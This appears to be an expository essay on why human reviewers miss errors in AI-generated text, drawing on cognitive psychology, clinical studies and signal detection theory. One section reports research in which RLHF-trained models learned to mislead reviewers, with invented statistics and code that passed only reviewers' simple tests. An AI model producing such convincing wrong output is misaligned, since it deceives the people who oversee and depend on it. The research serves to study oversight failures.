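A reviewer can also check a text against a list of required content. For trial summaries, the list might contain the number of patients who finished, the main result, the common side effects and any serious harms. To check the last item, she would go to the report, where she would find the hospital cases. The summary gets two of the four items right, which gives the team a measure of recall. Whoever writes the list has to do so without using the summary, because otherwise the list will have the same gaps.

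A fixed list misses anything unusual, such as a trial that stopped early. A reviewer can instead build a list from each source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When asked an open-ended question about problems, the models could not reliably tell incomplete notes from complete ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still flagged only 25% or 37% of the incomplete notes, depending on the method.

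People may have less trouble detecting omissions than these models. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error experiment in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Perhaps this is because physicians know from experience what a note should contain. A crowdworker who has never written a clinical note would not have that advantage.

It's also hard to decide what belongs on the list. An expert's own version of the text may not be a reliable guide. Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of 98 clinician-written notes. In the larger of the two collections they checked, over half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Their standard was strict, because a good short note can leave out some facts.

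Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the records a doctor would include in a summary. Their system then looks for highly ranked sentences that a new summary doesn't cover. Clinicians reviewed ten possible omissions per summary, of which an average of 5.6 were real according to at least one of two clinicians. That is a lenient count, but ten sentences are far easier to check than a whole patient record.

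### Whether error rates apply to generated documents

Williams also doubts that anyone can measure the reliability of generated documents the way lawyers measure the reliability of document search. In a lawsuit, software can pick the relevant files out of a fixed collection, and lawyers can label a sample to estimate how many relevant files it found. Williams argues that a generated brief is a single piece of writing, not a sample from anything, so "Statistical methods do not apply".

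That is true of a single brief but not of a tool's briefs taken together. The clinical notes in *One note in three* were also individual pieces of writing, and Fox and colleagues could still report that 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one verified failure (interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The figure applies to those three products and similar consultations, and only to the kinds of error the researchers looked for.

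Williams also asks for measured failure rates for each legal task and cites a study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Both make sense only if statistics apply. Later in the paper, Williams argues more convincingly that experts may disagree on the correct answer, that checking can take as long as writing, and that a single invented citation in a filed brief can be unacceptable however rare such errors are. These problems make error rates hard to measure and sometimes insufficient, but they don't make measurement impossible.

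Suppose a law firm picks 100 of its machine-drafted briefs at random, repeats the search for controlling cases, and finds that eight briefs omit one. The estimated omission rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The firm can use this estimate to help decide whether to repeat the search for every brief, but a lawyer who wants to know whether a particular brief omits a controlling case still has to do the search for that brief.

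## Why well-written errors get past reviewers

A reviewer can follow any of these procedures with the trial report open beside her and still accept "The trial followed 240 patients to completion." That sentence is a fluent error, a false or unsupported statement written clearly and confidently, with no surface sign of being wrong. A garbled version, such as "240 patient completion the followed", would prompt a reviewer to check it. Because the actual sentence reads as competent work, she needs some other reason to look up the number.

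The reviewer might miss the error because she doesn't know that patients drop out of trials, and that a report therefore gives separate numbers for enrolment and completion. She might know this but not think of it while reading. Or she might take the good prose as a sign that the sentence is accurate. That is often a reasonable guess with human writers, since someone who writes clearly about a trial has probably understood it, but a model can write clearly about things it gets wrong.

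The remedy depends on why reviewers miss the error. Hiring an expert helps if they lack the knowledge to catch it. If they have the knowledge but don't use it, they need something that draws their attention to the number. If they are relying on the prose, it may help to extract the claims from it before anyone checks them.

A team could find out which explanation applies by testing its reviewers in other ways. Each explanation predicts different results:

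| The reviewer... | Asked how many patients finished, without the summary | Asked whether this one sentence is true | Shown the same error in clumsy prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacks the knowledge | Doesn't know | Still accepts it | Still accepts it |
| has the knowledge but doesn't use it | Answers correctly | Rejects it | Probably still accepts it |
| takes good prose as a sign of accuracy | May or may not know | May still accept it | Is more likely to reject it, but also rejects more correct sentences |

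The last column works only if the team also shows reviewers correct sentences in clumsy prose. Suppose clumsy prose raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The reviewers are then more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong. More than one explanation can apply to the same reviewer, because someone who can't judge a claim has little to go on except how it is written.

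### Knowing the fact and missing the error

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated in 1981 (cited in Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered four distorted questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge.

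The Moses illusion depends on how similar the wrong name is to the right one. It disappeared when Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name instead of Moses's. Moses is much more similar to Noah, since both are Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) describe the explanation they consider best supported, which is that readers first quickly compare a sentence with what they know and inspect it carefully only if they notice a possible mismatch. Moses, unlike Nixon, is similar enough to Noah to pass that first comparison.

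"240 patients" would pass it too, because the number comes from the report and is a plausible size for a trial. Many errors in machine-written text are probably like this, because a model that confuses two numbers or two drugs from the same source still produces text that fits the topic.

Reder and Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice the wrong name and politely ignore it. They told some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small slips. Overlooking slips was easier, though it should have been harder if people had to take the extra step of noticing a slip before ignoring it.

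Speckmann and Unkelbach ran another test that offered "can't say" as an answer to every question. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. On average, the students chose the Moses-type answer for 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions and "can't say" for 7.88. They also chose "can't say" for an average of 2.12 of the 20 sound questions. If these students had been reviewers, they would have caught 39% of the errors and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items.

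Some students missed distortions because they didn't know the facts. When the researchers directly asked 120 other students from the same population questions such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark, they answered 69.7% correctly. If only people who know a fact can catch its distortion, those people caught at most about 57% of the distortions (39.4% divided by 69.7%). This suggests that people with the right knowledge missed more than four in ten, though the estimate is rough because it combines two groups of students.

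In two later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win or lose money on their answers, which weakened the illusion only slightly. The experiments used trivia questions, which are very different from clinical summaries, but the result gives little reason to expect that an accuracy bonus alone would make reviewers catch most fluent errors.

Changing the task seems to help more. In Erickson and Mattson's second study, participants judged whether the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" was true or false, and the share of wrong answers fell to 26.5%. It isn't clear why, because this version both moved Moses to the front and asked people to judge truth instead of supplying a number. Either way, the result supports checking one claim at a time. The original question about the number of animals presupposes that Moses was on the Ark, whereas a list of single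 claims would include "Moses took the animals" as a separate item. A reviewer who has to find the supporting passage for each item doesn't rely on noticing that something is odd.

### Physicians who sent the wrong drafts

Physicians have also missed serious errors in machine-written text about their own field. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply that an AI system had drafted. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors:

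- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that a patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

For each of the four errors, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make a sufficient correction, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that only one physician dealt with all four, and that the physicians missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts on average.

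Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each wrong draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 left each error in place or only partly fixed it, four to eight of them must have edited the draft without fully correcting the error. For example, a physician might have made the greeting warmer and left the advice about stomach viruses alone. A team that counts every edited draft as checked would therefore overestimate how much checking took place.

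The four errors probably don't have the same cause. Vaccination guidance changes often, so some physicians may not have known that the draft was out of date. It is much harder to believe that most of them didn't know the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, which Medical Economics calls "textbook", yet only five of the 20 flagged that draft. At least 13 physicians also missed a misspelled drug name, which is visible on the page, so polished prose can't be the whole explanation.

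Biro and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including fatigue, a tendency to assume the draft agrees with one's own view, and difficulty thinking of another diagnosis once a plausible one is on the screen. They also think attention may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. All 20 physicians saw drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis from the child's message alone. If physicians without a draft recognised it much more often, lack of knowledge could not explain the difference.

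The sample is small. If five of 20 physicians flag an error, the catch rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. The participants all worked in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, and the experiment covered only four errors. It was also a simulation, so the physicians may have taken less care because no real child was at risk, or more care because researchers would look at their replies. The results are better evidence that experienced physicians can miss serious errors than of how often they do in practice.

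The physicians didn't seem to notice how much they had missed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although 95% had just sent at least one reply containing an error. Asking reviewers whether a tool is accurate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the errors they catch.

### Whether easy reading lowers a reviewer's guard

Song and Schwarz proposed that people scrutinise a text less when it is easy to read, because they mistake ease of reading for familiarity and are more willing to accept something familiar. To test this, they gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear font or a grey script font that was harder to read. Of the 17 students who saw the clear font, 15 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 (53%) who saw the script font.

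The students also answered an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. With the clear font, 88% named Switzerland, but with the script font only 53% did. The script font thus prevented as many correct answers to this question as wrong answers to the distorted one. It seems to have made students doubt whatever answer came to mind first, whether or not it was right. A second experiment with 60 students and a different distorted question showed a similar pattern, although the drop in correct answers to the ordinary question was too small to rule out chance.

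Students at the University of California, San Diego later repeated the first experiment online for a course. In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), 92% of participants answered "two" with the clear font and 69% with the script font. This agrees with the original, but the result only just reached statistical significance. The project is also unreviewed and used a single distorted question, with 51 participants in the main analysis.

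Larger tests have found little support for related claims about reading ease. In one well-known experiment, people solved counterintuitive maths problems more often when the font was hard to read, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) updated the analysis to 18 results and estimated the effect at −0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.03. Any benefit of hard-to-read fonts for such problems is therefore too small to matter.

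Researchers have also studied whether text seems truer when it is easier to read. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz reported that people were more likely to believe statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested a later version of this claim in two online studies. Participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

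These failures don't directly refute the Moses result, because solving a maths problem and noticing a wrong name are different tasks. But they weaken its explanation, that a hard-to-read font makes people think more carefully. A team that printed its drafts in such a font would be relying on a few small experiments, in one of which correct answers declined as much as wrong ones.

Fonts are also a poor stand-in for prose. A 2000 study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, which Song and Schwarz cite, comes closer because it changed the wording. People were more likely to accept a saying as true when it rhymed, as in "woes unite foes", than when a synonym removed the rhyme. This is some evidence that style can affect belief, but a rhyming proverb is very different from a trial summary.

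### What happens when a model learns from approval

Research on language models offers further evidence that people respond to how an answer sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) for the finding that people approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive. They cite other studies for the same problem with long answers and answers that flatter the reader.

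If people approve well-written answers that contain errors, a developer who trains a model on their approval may teach it to sound right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The training therefore rewards answers that people would approve, whether or not those answers are correct.

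Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affected human reviewers' judgments of a model's output. For question answering, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write tests for it. Reviewers judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and no reviewer saw the same question twice.

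Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other using the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The catch rates below are 100% minus the paper's false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

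| | Reviewers' wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Catch rate, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Question answering, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Reviewers approved 41 of every 100 wrong answers before the model was trained on task-specific judgements and 65 afterwards, more than the 50 they would have approved by tossing a coin. In all three cases, reviewers approved the trained models' output more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct output barely rose. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving.

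Reviewers seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for question answering both before and after RLHF, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it. They also had a reason to try, because a correct verdict on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, its answers improved and its wrong ones misled reviewers far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

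On question answering, errors were harder to spot in the trained models' arguments. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end up defending answer B, which reviewers noticed easily. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical mistakes were subtler. In one case the trained model supported its wrong answer with invented statistics, and a reviewer wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." That reviewer seems to have treated the figures as evidence without finding them in the passage. But reading the whole passage would have taken most people around 15 minutes, so a reviewer with three minutes often lacked the knowledge she needed, even with the source on her screen.

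The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than those from before training, so good prose can't explain the programming results. They were more complicated and less neatly divided into parts, which led students to rely more on their own tests. Each student wrote three to five tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, only the trained model's program misled the reviewers, although it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier version's program passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

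Reviewers probably rely on more than good prose as a sign of accuracy. They look for whatever easily checked signs usually separate right answers from wrong ones, such as consistency in an argument or a passed test in a program. Training on approval makes those signs less reliable, because a wrong answer that has them earns the model the same reward as a right one.

The experiment was limited to small models from 2023 and two kinds of task, and only ten people reviewed the programs. Reviewers could only accept or reject each output, and they might have done better if they could have marked errors or checked individual claims. The exact figures are a poor guide to the models that reviewers see now. But the same thing could happen wherever a developer rewards quick approval from people, and a stronger model may be better at getting that approval.

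Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically by looking for patterns in the model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on their own model. Although this tested software rather than human reviewers, it suggests caution when measuring reviewers with planted errors, because deliberate errors may be easier to find than those a model has learned to make by accident.

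### Warnings, sources and knowledge of typical failures

A warning can make reviewers doubt an AI system's answer without changing whether they check it or rely on it in the end. This limits warnings as a remedy when reviewers miss errors because they don't think to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people who used AI systems to get something done. It separates doubt, checking and reliance, which studies often mix up.

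The evidence that general warnings help is weak. The review cites a randomised trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning lowered people's general trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims from an AI.

A warning can also make people doubt good and bad advice alike. Bo and colleagues had 400 participants solve logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. They tried a disclaimer, highlighting words with high model uncertainty, and advice that only implied the answer. Each made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some cases, but participants generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after a poor decision. Reviewers who responded this way would catch more errors but also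 flag more correct text.

Doubt does not always lead to checking. Liu and colleagues put plausible false statements into a model's answers and recorded how 77 people worked with them. According to Blanchard and colleagues, those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs without trying to understand the task. Sometimes they hesitated over a false statement and accepted it anyway. People who already hesitate need a quick way to look up the claim, and another warning would do little for them.

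Kim and colleagues found that explanations alone made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. A team that asks a model to justify each label may be making the wrong labels more convincing. Asking for the supporting passage instead gives the reviewer something to compare with the label.

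Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. This helps only while models make such mistakes, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, inconsistencies were among the signs of error that became rarer after training.

The most promising result in the review comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. These descriptions improved error detection in three domains. A reviewer can use such a description to decide which sentences to check, which she can't do with a general warning like "this model may make mistakes", since it applies to all four sentences of the trial summary. If she knows that "this model often reports enrolled patients as having finished", she will check the number in the first sentence even if nothing about it looks suspicious, so the method also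 works on fluent errors.

A simple instruction may help too, if it tells people what to do. Participants solved substantially more verbal trick questions when Sirota and colleagues told them to pay attention to such questions and reflect on them. That seems to conflict with the Moses studies, where people missed about half of the distortions after a warning that there would be some. One possible reason is that the Moses participants heard only that some questions might be unanswerable, and weren't told to stop and think about each one.

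The benefit of longer training or practice is less clear. Speckmann and Unkelbach note that expertise reduces the Moses illusion, but Blanchard and colleagues point to evidence that even experts can struggle to tell where an AI system will do badly, and list training among the questions for future research. Most of the people in these studies were also trying to finish a task of their own. A hired reviewer already knows she is looking for errors, so she would probably learn even less from a general warning than they did.

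A team with good provenance records can write its own descriptions of typical failures. If an auditor finds that 12 of 200 summaries by Model A gave the number of patients who enrolled as the number who finished, the team can add that error to the instruction sheet for the next batch and ask reviewers to look up the completion figure every time. It should update the sheet whenever the model changes, since a new version may get the patient numbers right but confuse the drugs.

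## How rare errors, time pressure and long sessions affect review

A reviewer who knows which mistakes to look for still has to decide how much doubt justifies a flag. She will catch more errors if she flags every number that looks slightly odd than if she flags only those she is sure are wrong, but she will also send back more correct summaries. Changing how readily she flags numbers does not make her better at telling a wrong number from a right one.

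### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from her willingness to flag. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well she tells errors from correct text. Her criterion, *c*, is how much evidence she needs before she flags something. Anyone who knows her catch rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* can calculate both:

$$d' = z(d) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(d) + z(f)]$$

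Here *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. The formulas assume that every text gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and that she flags the text when this impression is strong enough. They also assume that the strength of the impression follows one bell curve for correct texts and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. *d*′ is not the catch rate, although the symbols are similar.

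The reviewer in the earlier example caught 50% of the wrong answers and flagged 10% of the correct ones, which gives *d*′ = 1.28 and *c* = 0.64. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, if her criterion changes but her sensitivity doesn't.

| | Lenient (*c* = 0.12) | Original (*c* = 0.64) | Strict (*c* = 1.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 22% | 10% | 4% |
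| Errors that escape | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers she flags | 201 | 90 | 32 |

The stricter criterion alone lowers her catch rate from 50% to 30%, although she understands the material as well as before. Better sensitivity would let her catch more errors without raising more false alarms. With *d*′ = 2 and the original false-alarm rate of 10%, she would catch 76% of the errors.

A strict criterion can be a sensible response to rare errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the original reviewer makes 104 mistakes (5 missed errors and 99 false alarms), while someone who accepts every answer without reading it makes only 10. If a project scores reviewers by their share of correct verdicts, the original reviewer gets about 90% and the one who reads nothing gets 99%. A project that wants reviewers to catch errors has to count a missed error as worse than a false alarm, and tell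 reviewers that it does.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people look for tools in displays of overlapping photographs. Each person searched 200 displays of which half contained a tool, 200 of which 10% did, and 2,000 of which 1% did, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

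In a later experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital, researchers slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare (WBUR, 2011). The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe warned against taking 30% as the hospital's usual error rate, and the two readings also differed in ways other than how common cancer was. Still, a team that tests its reviewers on a batch with many errors could easily overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.

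*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of displays had a target with searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, differed by only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, than among beginners.

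The size of the shift is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely reason. They were also able to analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the rest lacked the necessary data.

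Some misses may happen only because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people who press "no target" almost every time sometimes press it too quickly, even though they have seen the target. They found that people could catch these mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. But in harder searches, such as simulated X-rays of luggage, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is therefore worth having in an annotation tool, but it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the error.

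### Feedback can make the effect stronger

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every answer whether they were right increased the criterion shift by about 0.97 standard deviations, though the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Their explanation is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing.

Many reviewers of machine-written text probably get little feedback of this kind. Someone who accepts 1,000 summaries may never learn which verdicts were wrong. In some experiments that withheld feedback, including one on road hazards and another on identifying cancerous blood cells, rarity did not make people more reluctant to report a target. The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, so its rise in misses from 7% to 30% may overstate the effect on reviewers who get little feedback.

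Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes broaden a category when its members become rare, including borderline cases they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who rarely sees a wrong patient number might begin to flag harmless simplifications, such as "about 200 patients" for 212. Her flag count would then stay steady while the flags became less useful, so a team that monitors only the count would not notice.

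### Attempts to reduce the effect

Most attempts to get people to miss fewer rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an early series of seven manipulations, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. It reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists later failures. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not help. Filming them improved their detection in general but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Evidence on having two people search the same display is mixed.

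The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then pick something in every display, including those without a target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. Asking a reviewer for "the most doubtful claim in this summary" could have the same weakness, since she would still have to decide whether that claim is wrong.

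Becker and colleagues had more success with extra targets. They analysed data from 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback, either in one block or spread through the session, raised the share of Ts that students found in the real displays. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76). False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

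In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the practice displays contained the matching kind. Becker and colleagues concluded that practice displays work by making targets seem more common, but only if the practice targets closely resemble the real ones. For text, the equivalent would be planted errors that resemble the model's real mistakes.

People's motives and beliefs about their own performance matter too. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, gave people searching mammograms exaggerated reports of how much they had missed. According to Caruso and colleagues, this reversed the usual tendency to miss rare targets and made people too ready to report a cancer. An employer could hardly use this method, because it would have to keep lying to its reviewers, and they would flag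 too much correct text.

### What this predicts as models improve

A more accurate model usually leaves fewer errors after review, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. At the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues, review would leave 35 errors in 1,000 texts that started with 500, and 3 errors in 1,000 texts that started with 10. Review adds less in the second case because it removes 7 errors instead of 465.

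The number of errors that escape review rises only if the miss rate grows faster than the error rate falls. This might happen with very rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs based the analysis, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, on millions of searches.

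Suppose reviewers checked 100,000 summaries and missed errors at the same rates as those players. If 1% of the summaries named the wrong drug, reviewers would miss 80 of the 1,000 errors. If a better model reduced the share to 0.15%, they would miss about 110 of the 150. This is a rough illustration at best, because the game's rare items may also have been harder to see. But the data suggest that a reviewer who often sees one kind of error can still overlook a rare kind. A model with a total error rate of 5% could make many rare kinds of error.

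### Whether the effect applies to text

The experiments above used images or arrays of letters, so they did not test whether the results extend to text. A reviewer reads a summary in order and, if she works claim by claim, must judge each sentence, so she cannot stop halfway as easily as someone scanning a photograph. However common errors are, she may also accept a fluent one if she doesn't know the fact or doesn't think to look it up.

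On the other hand, a strict criterion is a way of deciding and does not depend on pictures. The closest comparison to checking a claim against its source may be an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, since both tasks involve comparing two things. Caruso and colleagues report that rare mismatches were harder to detect only when people got feedback.

The physicians who sent wrong drafts to patients may have paid less attention because most drafts were good, but we can't tell without a comparison group that received more wrong drafts. A team could test this by putting the same 50 wrong summaries into two sets, one with half of its summaries wrong and one with 2% wrong, and randomly assigning each reviewer to one set. If reviewers of the second set catch fewer of the 50, the team can compare the two groups' false-alarm rates to see whether those reviewers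 were less willing to flag summaries or less able to spot errors.

### Long sessions

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it is the usual reason people worry about long annotation sessions.

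Unlike the signals in Mackworth's task, a summary stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between vigilance experiments, where signals quickly disappear, and radiology, where the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A reviewer whose attention lapses for five seconds can reread the sentence if she notices the lapse.

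A reviewer may not notice a rare error. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people only become less willing to report targets when they are rare. If this holds for reviewers, telling them to flag more readily would not help much, because a distracted reviewer would have no suspicion to act on.

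The common remedies for long sessions would act on different parts of the problem:

- Breaks and shorter batches give attention less time to drift, but the reviewer returns to text in which errors are just as rare.
- Rotation between tasks may relieve boredom. It also means that a reviewer who has got used to checking patient numbers has to start afresh with, say, legal citations.
- Mixing difficult items with easy ones helps only if the difficult ones give her a reason to look closely. Otherwise she may spend her effort on them and hurry through the rest.

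Mixing output from good and bad models can increase the number of missed errors. For example, 1,000 summaries from one model might contain 100 errors, and 1,000 from a better model might contain 10. If reviewers catch 80% of the first model's errors and 60% of the second's when they review the two sets separately, they miss 24 errors. If they catch 75% of both when the sets are mixed, they miss about 28. Mixing helps them catch more of the better model's errors, but they miss more of the other model's, which are ten times as common.

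A team can check whether its reviewers catch fewer errors as a session goes on by putting the items in random order and comparing the catch rate early and late in the session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, the team needs about 170 wrong items from each part of the session. Counting flags is not enough, because fewer flags late in the session could also mean that the reviewer has become better at recognising correct text.

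### Time limits

A time limit can cap the share of errors that even a careful reviewer catches. If checking a claim against its source takes 30 seconds, a reviewer with two minutes can check only four of the eight claims in a summary. If errors are equally likely in all eight and she can't tell where to look, she can expect to find at most half of them, plus any she notices without checking. The reviewers who judged answers for Wen and colleagues had a similar problem, since most had too little time to read the whole passage.

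Some evidence on time pressure comes from real work in another profession, patent examination. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2017), which found that when a promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Examiners who run out of time apparently tend to approve, perhaps because only a rejection needs a reason. Annotation tools often make rejection harder in the same way, since accepting a label takes one click while rejecting it may require a category and a comment.

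Reviewers need more time in such cases, but it doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to answer slowly did not make them find rare targets more often, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the criterion shift. A reviewer who expects no errors can spend four minutes on a summary without opening the trial report, so a log showing four minutes per item is weak evidence that she checked eight claims, although 20 seconds is good evidence that she did not.

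### When reviewers have more text than they can check

Naito argues that overloaded institutions carry on approving without really reviewing. His starting point is a simple inequality:

$$V \times L \le C$$

*V* is the number of texts that need review, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers have to skip some texts or examine each one less thoroughly, and either way they catch a smaller share of errors. Some approve or reject whole batches, and others go by the author's reputation or affiliation. Naito says the institution still seems to work from the outside, because reviewers keep approving texts and reporting their throughput.

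An institution may not notice that time pressure is making its reviewers miss more errors, because it sees only the errors they find. Suppose it receives 10,000 texts, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They find 600 and miss 400. Now suppose the number of texts doubles, each gets half as much time, and the catch rate falls to 30%. Reviewers again find 600 errors, but they miss 1,400.

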